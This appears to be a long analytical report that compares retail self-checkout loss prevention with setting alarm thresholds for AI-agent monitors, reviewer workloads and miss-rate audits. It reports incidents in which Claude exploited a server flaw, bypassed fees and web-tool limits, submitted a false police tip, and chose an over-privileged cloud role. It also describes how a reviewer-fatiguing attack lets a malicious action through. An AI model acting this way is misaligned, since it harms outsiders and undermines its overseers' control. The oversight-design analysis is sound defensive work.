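If each incident corresponded to one transcript, only about one in 2.3 million of the transcripts passed to Claude contained an incident. That would be far too many false alarms for human reviewers. At one minute per transcript, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read all 9.2 million. Using a model can still make sense, because each extra transcript costs little and nobody has to stop working during the review. A large search makes similar incidents less likely to remain hidden, but it can't undo an intrusion that happened months earlier.

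### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed another group of problems from its tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four types. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier intrusions.

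In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

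CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notification to 7 October, 81 days after the submission. Most of that delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover it, which would leave at most about 19 days between discovery and notification.

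The delay did little damage because the website's spam filter had caught the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, a warning within 30 minutes might have prevented any wasted work, but one after 81 days would almost certainly have come too late. OpenAI's search for unhappy users wouldn't have helped either, because the test had no user.

Blocking looks like the better choice for this kind of action. A false alarm in an automated test wastes a test run but doesn't interrupt a customer, so C is low. A submitted form may be impossible to withdraw, so r is also low. Anthropic could have made its tests stop before submitting any form on a real website unless someone had approved the site. This would have blocked many harmless submissions, but it would not have required a classifier to recognise a false murder tip.

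### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The restriction will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). In terms of the cost rule, this sets the threshold for live web actions in those tests to zero.

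The reported damage is too small to explain this by itself. If Anthropic had cared only about a tip that went to a spam folder, a stricter threshold for sensitive forms would probably have been enough. But the company had also learned that some misbehaviour could go unnoticed for months. When an operator doesn't know what else its monitor has missed, small known losses are poor evidence that the undetected losses are small.

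The earlier intrusions probably mattered too. Anthropic had already disclosed four cases of unauthorised access, and it briefed the White House because of the government websites. It may have been reacting to the whole series, so the suspension doesn't clearly show that one minor miss can shut down an activity. The suspension was also fairly easy to impose because it affected Anthropic's own tests, not its customers' work.

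Even so, an operator should include the risk of a blunt restriction in the cost of a miss. If a miss does €100 of direct damage and a false alarm costs €10, the blocking threshold is about 9%. If each miss also has a 1% chance of causing a suspension that costs €1 million in lost testing, the expected cost of a miss rises by €10,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Both added figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such a chance well from one company's experience. But even a small chance of such a large loss can outweigh the direct damage.

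The suspension also limits safety testing, because tests without live access can't show how Claude behaves on real websites, where some of this misbehaviour appeared. Simulated sites could replace part of that testing, provided the models behave on them as they would on real ones.

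## What shops and agent operators have in common, and where they differ

Anthropic cut off web access in its internal tests after learning that some misbehaviour had gone unnoticed for months. Some shops have also tightened their checks after losses built up, but shops and agent users have more often loosened theirs. The table compares the four retail checks with the three checks on AI agents.

| Check | What it covers | Who pays for a false alarm | Who pays for a miss | Who answers alerts | How it became looser | How misses come to light |
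|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout scales | Weight of bagged items | Shopper, attendant, people waiting | Shop | Attendant | Shops switch the scales off or ignore the first mismatch | Stock counts |
| Checkout cameras | Items passing the scanner | Shopper, attendant | Shop | Shopper, then attendant | No clear case, though Walmart employees discussed a shutdown | People watch sample video |
| Scan-and-go checks | A sample of baskets | Shopper, and the shop if the shopper leaves for good | Shop | Employee near the payment point | Staff rescan only a few items | Random full rescans |
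| Attendant's response | Alerts from every machine | Attendant, people waiting | Shop | Attendant | Staff ignore alerts or clear them without looking | Shops rarely check |
| Permission prompts | Commands that could do harm | User | User, colleagues, outsiders | User | Users write allow-rules or bypass the prompts | Planted dangerous commands |
| Auto mode | Most commands, and changes outside the project | Agent, sometimes the user | User, colleagues, outsiders | Agent, then user | Anthropic dropped some default blocks | Known harmful actions, planted commands, staged attacks |
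| Later review | Records of what the agent did | Reviewer | User, colleagues, outsiders | Model, then a person | No known case | Past incidents, simulated attacks, audits |

### Why feedback favours loosening

False alarms annoy identifiable people immediately, while misses are discovered late or never. If the people who set the threshold respond to the errors they hear about, they will tend to loosen the check. Each step holds in most of the seven cases, but not all.

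False alarms are often hard to overlook because they interrupt people. A shopper waits at a frozen screen for an attendant to walk over, or a programmer stops work to read a prompt. The shopper and the attendant can complain, and the programmer can change the setting. Other false alarms go unreported, such as when a wrongly accused customer starts shopping elsewhere, or when auto mode wrongly refuses an action and the agent finds another route.

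Misses are much easier to overlook than false alarms. Stock counts reveal losses late and don't show what caused them, so the figures are easy to dispute. One interviewee told ECR Retail Loss Group that self-checkout loss was "one of those numbers that the Operations Team could dismiss or refute". Another complained that the development team blamed other causes whenever the data showed losses rising. Reviewer overload is also hard to see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people can stop scrutinising what agents do long before any particular failure gets past them. Some of an agent monitor's misses soon become obvious, though. A company will probably notice within minutes that its live database has gone, but may not notice a leaked password for months.

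There is also good evidence that people respond to the friction they feel. The retailer that set its machines to ignore the first mismatch described this as a decision about service, not losses. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

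The cost rule shows how far this could move a threshold. Suppose the person who sets it notices a share a of the cost of false alarms and a share m of the cost of misses. That person will act as if the right threshold were

aC/(aC + mB).

When the right threshold is 10%, someone who notices every false alarm but only one miss in ten will settle on about 53%.

Loosening can still be the right decision. Manual mode in Claude Code starts with a threshold close to zero, so some loosening is probably an improvement. But complaints keep falling as the threshold rises, even past the best setting, so operators can't use a drop in complaints to decide when to stop raising it.

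### Shops that kept or tightened their checks

Most of the retailers in ECR Retail Loss Group's 2018 study kept their scales despite the complaints. Some may have done so simply because the machines came with them. Another likely reason is that large retailers employ loss-prevention staff, who have to answer for missing stock. Where nobody had good figures on losses, the people responsible for cutting friction often took the lack of data as permission to carry on, while loss-prevention staff grew alarmed. A company that puts someone in charge of misses gives that person a say in the decision, but a programmer working alone has no such colleague.

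Exit gates are a harder test, because shops added them despite complaints. NQ's *Fallowfield shoppers criticise Sainsbury’s recent security barriers* reports that 25 of the supermarket's Manchester stores had installed barriers that open when a shopper scans a receipt. The Fallowfield store said that its rate of stock loss was among the highest in the city and had recently risen, and that the barriers were now permanent. One student whose receipt had faded couldn't leave until a guard stepped in. Another customer accused the chain of holding people "hostage", according to The Independent's *Shoppers rage against supermarket’s scan-receipt-to-exit policy*.

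Feedback about misses eventually arrives and can outweigh complaints, but it is slow. Shoppers objected to the gates as soon as they noticed them, while the Fallowfield store expected to wait until the next financial year to see whether losses had fallen. The gates are also poorly suited to the problem the store described, unscanned goods, because someone who pays for nine items and hides another still gets a receipt that opens the gate.

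The earlier checks may also have been strict enough for their time. Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury’s customers slam latest security barrier rollout requiring shoppers to scan receipts* (2023) reports that Aldi, Morrisons and Primark had introduced similar barriers as concern about theft grew, at a time when food prices had risen by nearly 20% in a year. If more people had begun to steal, the higher base rate would justify a stricter check under the cost rule.

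Some American retailers have gone further. Dollar General removed self-checkout from 12,000 stores in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026). Target limited self-checkout to ten items at around the same time, but TechSpot attributes this to self-checkout working best for small purchases, so the limit is weaker evidence that retailers are reacting to losses.

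AI companies have also tightened their checks after visible failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused its long-running model after failures that its existing tests hadn't covered, then built new tests from those failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company's work on monitoring became more urgent because of an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model might have critical hacking abilities.

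These cases limit the argument to the periods between visible misses. A check can gradually loosen for months or years, then become much stricter after a bad stock count or a public incident. An individual programmer may never tighten their checks, since most will see many needless prompts before a serious accident.

### How an agent differs from a shopper

A shopper can take only what they can carry or push, which limits the loss from one visit, but an agent has no such limit. Anthropic describes two cases in which auto mode stopped an agent. In the first, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. In the second, the agent had instructions to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control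 of the cloud account.

The shop also bears most of its own losses, while the losses from an agent's mistake may fall on someone who gained nothing from the agent's work, such as the police force that received the false murder tip.

Shoppers mostly make their mistakes independently. The British grocer that listed its unscanned scan-and-go items found 486,000 of them, across more than 52,000 products. The 20 products that cost it the most made up only 3.4% of the total value, and no single source of confusion explains much of the loss. Shoppers do sometimes share an error. One drinks product showed both a shipping barcode and a product barcode, and a shopper who scanned the wrong one could easily think the item had gone through.

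Copies of one model are more likely than shoppers to fail together. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have an independent 2% chance of making a particular mistake on a given day. About 20 will make it, and the number will almost never exceed 40. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model share a flaw that affects all of them on 2% of days. The average is still 20 mistakes a day, but on most days there are none and on a few there are 1,000. A 30-day trial would have about a 55% chance of finding no mistakes. Real agents get different tasks, so their errors probably fall between these extremes.

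*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a safety argument from Google DeepMind. The reviewers call the comparison between AI systems and human employees weak, because AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, are more prone to shared failures, and may produce more than people can review. These differences also weaken a comparison with shoppers. However, an operator can correct a shared flaw in every copy of an agent at once, which a shop can't do with its customers.

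A blocked agent can also try again, whereas a blocked shopper might never return, so the threshold can be lower for agents. But retries can sometimes outweigh the benefit of catching failures. In the robot tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, where each false alarm meant a restart, one monitor caught 88% of failures but was worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 1%, and its actual rate was more than 7%.

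A shop can usually check whether an alarm was right by looking in the customer's bag, but people judging an agent may disagree even when they can see exactly what it did. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real people might disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but an agent monitor's miss rate depends on whose judgement counts as correct.

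Both shoppers and agents may adapt to a monitor. Shoppers learn one at a time and tell others, but if a monitor affects a model's results during training, every copy of that model may inherit what it learns. An operator should therefore measure its monitor's errors again whenever the agent changes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats monitoring agents without encouraging evasion as a separate problem, alongside auditing current traffic and testing on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

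### Lessons from other kinds of alarm

Researchers who study AI oversight have borrowed from hospitals, security teams and aviation, but nobody seems to have drawn on retail loss prevention. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research on alarm fatigue in intensive care and among security analysts. It proposes deciding what to send reviewers based on signs of their workload that the software already records. A shop could similarly hold back alerts about cheap items while the attendant is busy at another machine.

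Turan applies the same research to coding agents with a simple model of a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews. Accuracy then drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though the reviewer never sees the other actions.

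Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that a study of real reviewers would have to test it. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect looks especially doubtful, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking reviewers less often may help, but it won't make them good at judging commands they don't understand.

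*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever reviews an agent's output should not also benefit from approving it. A checkout attendant roughly meets that standard, since they don't receive the goods when they approve a sale, though approving it may end an argument. A programmer in manual mode doesn't meet it, because approving a command gets their own task finished sooner.

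The cost of false alarms may be the most useful thing agent operators can learn about from shops. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) caps an agent monitor's false-alarm rate but does not measure what a false alarm costs. Shops have begun to measure that cost by looking at attendants' workloads and customers' reactions.

Aviation may offer more lessons about misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal to separate AI incident reporting from legal liability, as aviation does, and to have independent bodies investigate the incidents. People would then have less reason to hide a miss, although a reporting system can't collect misses that nobody noticed. The paper also warns that models from other fields offer only partial lessons for AI.

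### Whether an agent operator can budget for harm

The most serious objection to learning from shops may be that they can budget for theft. A grocer has many small losses, so it can predict next year's total fairly well, build it into its prices and compare it with the wages it saves. An agent operator that tolerated losses in the same way would be accepting harm that it can't predict, may not be able to pay for, and may inflict on somebody else. On this view, operators shouldn't tolerate any misses, and they would draw the wrong lesson from the retail cases.

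But an operator can't eliminate misses without stopping almost everything, and a person reviewing every action would still miss some. More importantly, many of an agent's mistakes are as ordinary as a shopper's unscanned yoghurt. An operator can plan for routine, easily reversed errors and keep much stricter rules for severe ones.

Anthropic already does something like this in auto mode, which leaves project edits unreviewed but has no exception for data leaks. The Singapore Consensus describes a similar distinction in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can confirm a simple action or take back control and change the details before it runs. Shops also separate their checks, and can turn off the scales at busy times but not the age checks.

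For severe harms, nuclear regulation may be a better model than the way supermarkets handle losses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. A shop that discovers its losses at the annual stock count measures them only after they have happened.

This reply depends on sorting actions correctly, and agents are unreliable at that. Anthropic lists misjudging how far an action's effects reach as one of the main causes of dangerous behaviour, for example when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test-only one. The monitor may make the same mistake. Suppose a routine error costs €10 to undo, but one in 1,000 of the errors sorted as routine is actually severe and costs €100,000. The average cost is then about €110, and more than 90% of it comes from the misclassified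 errors.

Sorting also fails when the harm lies in a series of actions, which led OpenAI to monitor whole sequences. Errors that are reversible one at a time can become severe when hundreds of copies of an agent make them on the same afternoon, because people can't restore the files fast enough.

The reply is weakest when the harm falls on outsiders. A shop that accepts some theft risks its own money, but an operator that accepts some damage to other people's systems imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it. They can lose a day's work even when the error is reversible. The operator could compensate them for the lost work, but it can't make leaked data private again.

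## Working out a threshold

Once an operator has decided which harms it can tolerate, it can calculate a threshold from its own figures. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 consequential actions a day (commands and changes that could do damage), and 50 of them are harmful. A person needs three minutes to review one properly. The company uses the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026, taking the rates for the fast filter alone as its strict setting and those for the filter followed by the reasoning stage as its looser one. Auto mode sends most refusals back to the agent, but this company holds every flagged action until a person decides whether to allow it.

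| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 46.7 of 50 | 41.5 of 50 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 8,496 | 400 |
| Cases for review | about 8,540 | about 440 |
| Review time | 427 hours | 22 hours |
| Precision | 0.5% | 9.4% |

If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the strict setting needs about 71 reviewers and the looser one needs four. Four reviewers would have ten seconds per case to clear the strict setting's queue.

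### What overload does to the comparison

Nobody has measured what share of harmful actions reviewers would catch if they spent ten seconds on each case, so the calculation needs an assumption. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the strict setting's reviewers caught the same share, they would stop 6.4 harmful actions a day, or about 13% of the total. The looser setting would stop more if its reviewers caught over 15% of the harmful cases they saw.

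Those testers were answering prompts during their own coding sessions. Trained reviewers could do much better or somewhat worse, so the next table varies the assumption.

| Strict setting's reviewers catch | Harm stopped by the strict setting | Looser setting does better if its reviewers catch more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 13.6% | 13% | 15% |
| 40% | 37% | 45% |
| 60% | 56% | 68% |
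| 80% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 84% | Impossible |

The strict setting flags 12.5% more of the harmful actions, so the looser setting's reviewers must be 12.5% better at recognising them to catch as many. With 18 times as long to spend on each case, they probably would be, unless the strict setting's reviewers were already very good. The 12.5% figure comes from very few test actions, but even if the looser setting actually missed 30% of harmful actions, its reviewers would need to catch only 18% to beat the strict setting's overloaded reviewers.

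If the company hired all 71 reviewers instead, it would pay for about 8,100 extra reviews a day to flag 5.2 more harmful actions. At €2 a review, each extra harmful action flagged costs about €3,100, even if the reviewers never make a mistake and the delays cost nothing. The extra reviews are worth paying for only if the average harmful action does more damage than that.

A long queue also helps attackers. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't work at all until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. Both results depend on Turan's assumed fatigue curve, but the attack would work against any reviewer who gets careless as the queue grows.

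The company's own error rates will probably differ from the borrowed ones. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, thresholds meant to produce 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20% on new cases. If the looser setting's false alarms doubled, reviews would take 42 hours a day, and that setting would also overload the four reviewers. Other detectors are far worse at this base rate. One detector of hijacked agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) raised 12.2 false alerts for each real one when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.05% of runs were harmful, it would raise about 500.

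### Ranking cases when review time is fixed

The four reviewers have 24 hours a day between them, however many cases arrive. They should therefore start with the cases where a minute of review prevents the most harm. For each case, the company can calculate

(probability of harm × loss × share of the loss a review prevents) / minutes of review.

The figures below are invented.

| Held action | Probability of harm | Loss | Share prevented | Minutes | Harm averted per minute |
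|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant a role with full control of the cloud account | 2% | €50,000 | 90% | 10 | €90 |
| Delete branches on a shared server | 10% | €1,000 | 90% | 3 | €30 |
| Overwrite a scratch file | 60% | €5 | 90% | 1 | €2.70 |
| Run a long, unfamiliar script | 5% | €2,000 | 50% | 20 | €2.50 |

The scratch file is by far the most likely to be harmful, but it comes third on the list. The reviewers work down the list until their time runs out, and the value per minute of the last case they reach is that day's threshold. It might be €2 a minute on a quiet day and €20 on a busy one. At €2 a review, a reviewer's time costs about €0.67 a minute, so if the threshold stays at €20, there is a strong reason to hire more reviewers.

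Cases arrive throughout the day, so the company would start with a recent day's threshold and adjust it as the queue grows. It also has to decide what happens to held actions that nobody reviews. It could reasonably let the low-stakes ones run and cancel the high-stakes ones, but running them all at midnight would defeat the purpose of holding them.

When reviews vary in length, working down a list ranked by euros averted per minute can waste time. Suppose ten minutes remain, and one case takes four minutes and averts €60, while another takes all ten and averts €120. The first has the better rate, but choosing it leaves too little time for the second and so averts €60 less. Finding the best combination is called the knapsack problem. With hundreds of three-minute reviews, the simple ranking will be close enough.

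Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the source material. Ranking by risk, ease of correction and severity selected about 102, although both lists contained nearly the same number of wrong answers. But the second list left out more of the serious errors, because these were often hard to correct. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers themselves decided how easy each type of error was to correct.

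Ease of correction matters less when an action is held for approval than when it is reviewed afterward. A reviewer can refuse a deletion without knowing what the agent should have done instead, but once the files are gone, somebody has to restore them.

The likelihood of failure is also a poor guide to whether stepping in will help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated household tasks to the same point and tried each available response. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over to an expert was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%. They then trained a controller on these results. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to a stronger model 35% of the time and succeeded in 45% of tasks. A controller that relied on failure risk handed over 48% of the time and succeeded in 37%. The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning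 problems, so operators would have to check whether it holds for their own agents.

### A threshold for each response

Holding an action for a person is only one of the company's options. It can record the action and let it run, ask the agent to reconsider, hold the action, or stop the whole task. Each step up the scale costs more and prevents more harm. Moving to the next step pays when

p > extra cost / (extra share of harm prevented × loss).

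The table applies this to three sizes of loss. The costs apply every time the company uses the response, and the €9 for a hold is €2 for the review plus €7 for the delay.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Threshold if the loss is €100 | €1,000 | €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | €0 | 0% | – | – | – |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | €1 | 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Hold for a person | €9 | 90% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
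| Stop the task | €49 | 100% | Never | 40% | 4% |

For example, if the potential loss is €1,000, a hold costs €8 more than a request to reconsider and prevents a further 40% of the harm, or €400. The hold is therefore worth the extra cost when the probability of harm is above 8/400, or 2%.

To use these thresholds, the company needs the probability that each action is harmful. The two stages already sort actions into three groups, so the company can use the borrowed error rates to work out what share of each group is harmful, instead of relying on the classifier's own estimate.

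| Group | Actions a day | Harmful | Probability | Loss of €100 | €1,000 | €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter clears it | 91,458 | 3.3 | 0.004% | Record | Record | Record |
| Filter flags it, reasoning clears it | 8,101 | 5.2 | 0.06% | Record | Record | Reconsider |
| Both stages flag it | 441 | 41.5 | 9.4% | Reconsider | Hold | Stop |

The company can use the type of action and what it affects to estimate the loss. The middle group is useful because the company can send the most damaging actions in it back to the agent without giving the reviewers more work. A finer score would divide the actions further, if the company had checked how often actions with each score were harmful.

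The thresholds should change when reviewers are overloaded. If they catch only 13.6% of harmful cases, a hold prevents less harm than asking the agent to reconsider and costs nine times as much. The company should then drop the hold and stop tasks when the probability of a €1,000 loss passes about 10%. A milder shortage narrows the range in which a hold makes sense. If a minute spent on another case would avert €5 of losses, a three-minute review costs €15. A hold is then the best response when the probability of loss is between about 5% and 27%, compared with 2% to 40% when reviewers have plenty of time.

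The assumption that reconsidering prevents half the harm is the least certain figure here. The company can test it by recording what agents do after being asked to reconsider and having someone check a sample. Asking an agent to reconsider also reveals what the monitor flags, which is unwise if the agent has tried to escape a sandbox.

### CASEL, a simulated graded response

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, tested a graded response of this kind. For each action, their software estimates the probability of failure and the damage a failure would do. It chooses the response with the lowest total of remaining harm, computation and human effort. It can let the action run, verify it with a second check, try it in a sandbox or ask a person to approve it. Sandboxing is available only for reversible changes and approval only for serious irreversible ones.

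The researchers simulated tasks of 20 actions each and gave every method in the table except "No check" the same computing budget.

| How the method chooses | Tasks with serious harm | Tasks with no failed action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Highest probability of failure first | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Highest probability × damage first | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
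| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

Most of the improvement over the second row comes from taking damage into account, which the simpler rule in the third row also does. CASEL improves on that rule by reaching a similar level of harm with about 30% fewer requests to people. When the researchers allowed it only the second check, serious harm rose to 15.5%, so having several responses to choose from matters a lot. Giving each task a total risk allowance made results worse, because once a task had used up its allowance, the software focused on low-risk actions near the end.

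The simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of failures and that reviewers never tire. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every response, serious harm under CASEL tripled to 21%. Sending 8.7% of actions to a person would give this company 8,700 reviews a day, slightly more than its strict setting produces. The real share should be much lower, because failures are far more common in the simulation than in this deployment. The results support weighing probability by damage, but we can't use them to predict how much harm a real system would prevent.

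### Refusing an action whatever its estimated probability

For the most damaging actions, the threshold can fall below any probability the company can verify. Suppose its agents want to send customer records to an outside service 20 times a day, each legitimate transfer is worth €200, and a leak would cost €10 million. The threshold is 200/10,000,000, or one in 50,000. To rely on the monitor, the company would need good evidence that fewer than one in 50,000 of the transfers the monitor clears are leaks. That would take about 150,000 cleared transfers without a leak, or about 20 years at 20 a day.

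The company can avoid depending on that estimate by refusing every such transfer, but this costs €4,000 a day, or about €1.5 million a year. The refusals save as much as they cost if one transfer in 50,000 would have been a leak, but they cost 20 times what they save if the rate is one in a million. The company can't tell which rate is right.

This calculation changes if people have a cheaper way to do the same work. If an employee can make the transfer for an extra €10, the refusals cost about €73,000 a year. Employees leak data too, but one who knows the customer and the purpose of the transfer should make fewer mistakes than the agent. A blanket refusal therefore makes most sense when the harm is irreversible, the company can't verify the probability and people have another way to do legitimate work. The category of refused actions should also be narrow, since users who are refused repeatedly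 may switch the monitor off.

In Claude Code, Anthropic provides two kinds of refusal that a user's request can't override. A "hard deny" rule is written in ordinary language, so the classifier can still fail to recognise an action that fits it. A "deny" permission blocks commands that match a pattern before the classifier sees them, and no user can override it in settings that the organisation manages. Patterns can also miss commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, a similar rule that asks the user before running `git push` doesn't match the command if an option comes before the word "push". Removing the agent's access to the customer records would be more reliable than either kind of refusal.

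Configuration mistakes can also remove a refusal. An organisation that writes its own list of hard-deny rules and leaves out `"$defaults"` loses the built-in rule against data leaks. The company should test that its refusals still work after every settings change.

### How many reviews it takes to measure misses

To know whether its threshold is right, the company has to look at actions the monitor didn't flag. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no number of reviews of flagged cases can put a useful limit on the misses. If n randomly chosen unflagged actions all turn out to be harmless, the company can be 95% confident that the harmful share of unflagged actions is below

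1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same shortcut, the "rule of three", when a side effect never appears in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. It takes 59 clean reviews to get below 5% and 299 to get below 1%.

A limit of 1% is too high to be useful here. The looser setting leaves about 99,560 actions unflagged each day, so 299 clean reviews would be consistent with nearly 1,000 misses a day, while the company believes its agents take only 50 harmful actions a day in total. *CORA* (2026) describes a method for phone agents that caps the harmful share of the actions they carry out, and gives 1% as an example. This company would meet that cap without a monitor, because by its own estimate only 0.05% of its agents' actions are harmful.

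Showing that the monitor misses no more than ten harmful actions a day, a miss rate of 20%, would take about 29,800 reviews that find no misses, or 1,490 hours. The reviewers would probably find some misses, though. If the true miss rate is 17%, the chance of finding none in a sample that size is about 8%, and each miss found increases the number of reviews the company needs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that choosing each case based on earlier results can't greatly reduce that number.

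The company can find misses faster by looking where they are most likely. Among the actions that the filter flags and the reasoning stage clears, about one in 1,560 is harmful, compared with one in 27,700 of those the filter clears. Reviewing thirty actions a day from the first group would find about seven misses a year, while reviewing thirty a day from the second would probably find none. The second group still needs its own sample, since the filter may have an unknown blind spot. Each review should cover what the action did as well as the command itself, because checking only the command will find few misses.

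### Inserting test cases

Because real misses are so rare, inserted test cases are a better way to measure the miss rate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) explains that the precision of such an estimate depends on the number of known harmful cases, which are hard to collect when harm is rare. The company can create as many as it needs by inserting harmful actions that the software will never carry out. About 220 cases, which would take about six weeks at five a day, would measure a 17% miss rate to within 5 percentage points. If the monitor caught 59 out of 59 cases, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor's miss rate on such cases was below about 5%.

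The same cases can test the reviewers, as airports do with baggage screeners. Threat image projection adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, screeners who catch too few of the images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

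But screeners rated 34% of the images as unrealistic, either because the image looked wrong or because nobody would hide a weapon there. If they caught every threat in those images, they caught only about 82% of the threats in the realistic ones. Screeners saw a problem with 65% of the images where the threat was among loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those where it was in a bag.

An agent's reviewers might similarly learn to spot test cases, for example when the inserted command has nothing to do with the agent's task. The company could adapt real incidents to the work in progress and ask reviewers afterwards which cases looked artificial. The company also needs random reviews, because it can insert only the kinds of harm it has thought of.

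### Rules for changing the threshold

The company should write down what would justify loosening the threshold before anyone asks for it. Suppose a change would remove 100 false alarms a day, saving €900 at €9 a hold. Each extra harmful action let through costs €900, because a reviewer would have prevented 90% of a €1,000 loss. The change is therefore worthwhile only if it lets through an average of less than one extra harmful action a day, or 2% of the daily 50.

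To check this, the company should run the old and new thresholds on the same test cases. Raising the threshold on the same score can only add misses, so the company only needs to count the new ones. If 149 test cases produce no new misses, it can be 95% confident that the increase is below 2 percentage points. If there is one new miss, it would need about 240 cases to reach the same conclusion. Testing each threshold on a different set of cases would take thousands of cases, because chance differences between the sets would obscure such a small change.

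The company also needs regular figures on false alarms and misses in the same report. There are hundreds of false alarms every day, but the evidence on misses comes from a few test cases and random reviews. The report should give a range for the miss rate and the number of cases it is based on. Otherwise a week without a known miss will look like a reason to loosen the threshold. The company also needs new tests whenever the agent, the classifier or the company's rules change.

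*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for reviewers at each level of risk and tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeds the limit, the operator has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This makes the operator deal with overload openly instead of leaving reviewers to cope by reading less carefully.

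Exceptions need an expiry date. A team that adds three a week will have 156 after a year if none expires, but about 39 if each lasts 90 days. To renew one, somebody has to explain why the company still needs it. Some exceptions can be much shorter. For a single action that the user wanted, Anthropic suggests confirming it in the next message and letting Claude try again, which avoids a permanent rule.

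Emergency tightening should have a review date as well. After a serious miss, the company may be right to block a whole category of actions before it understands what went wrong. But if nobody has to reconsider the block, it can keep stopping honest users long after the company has fixed the cause.
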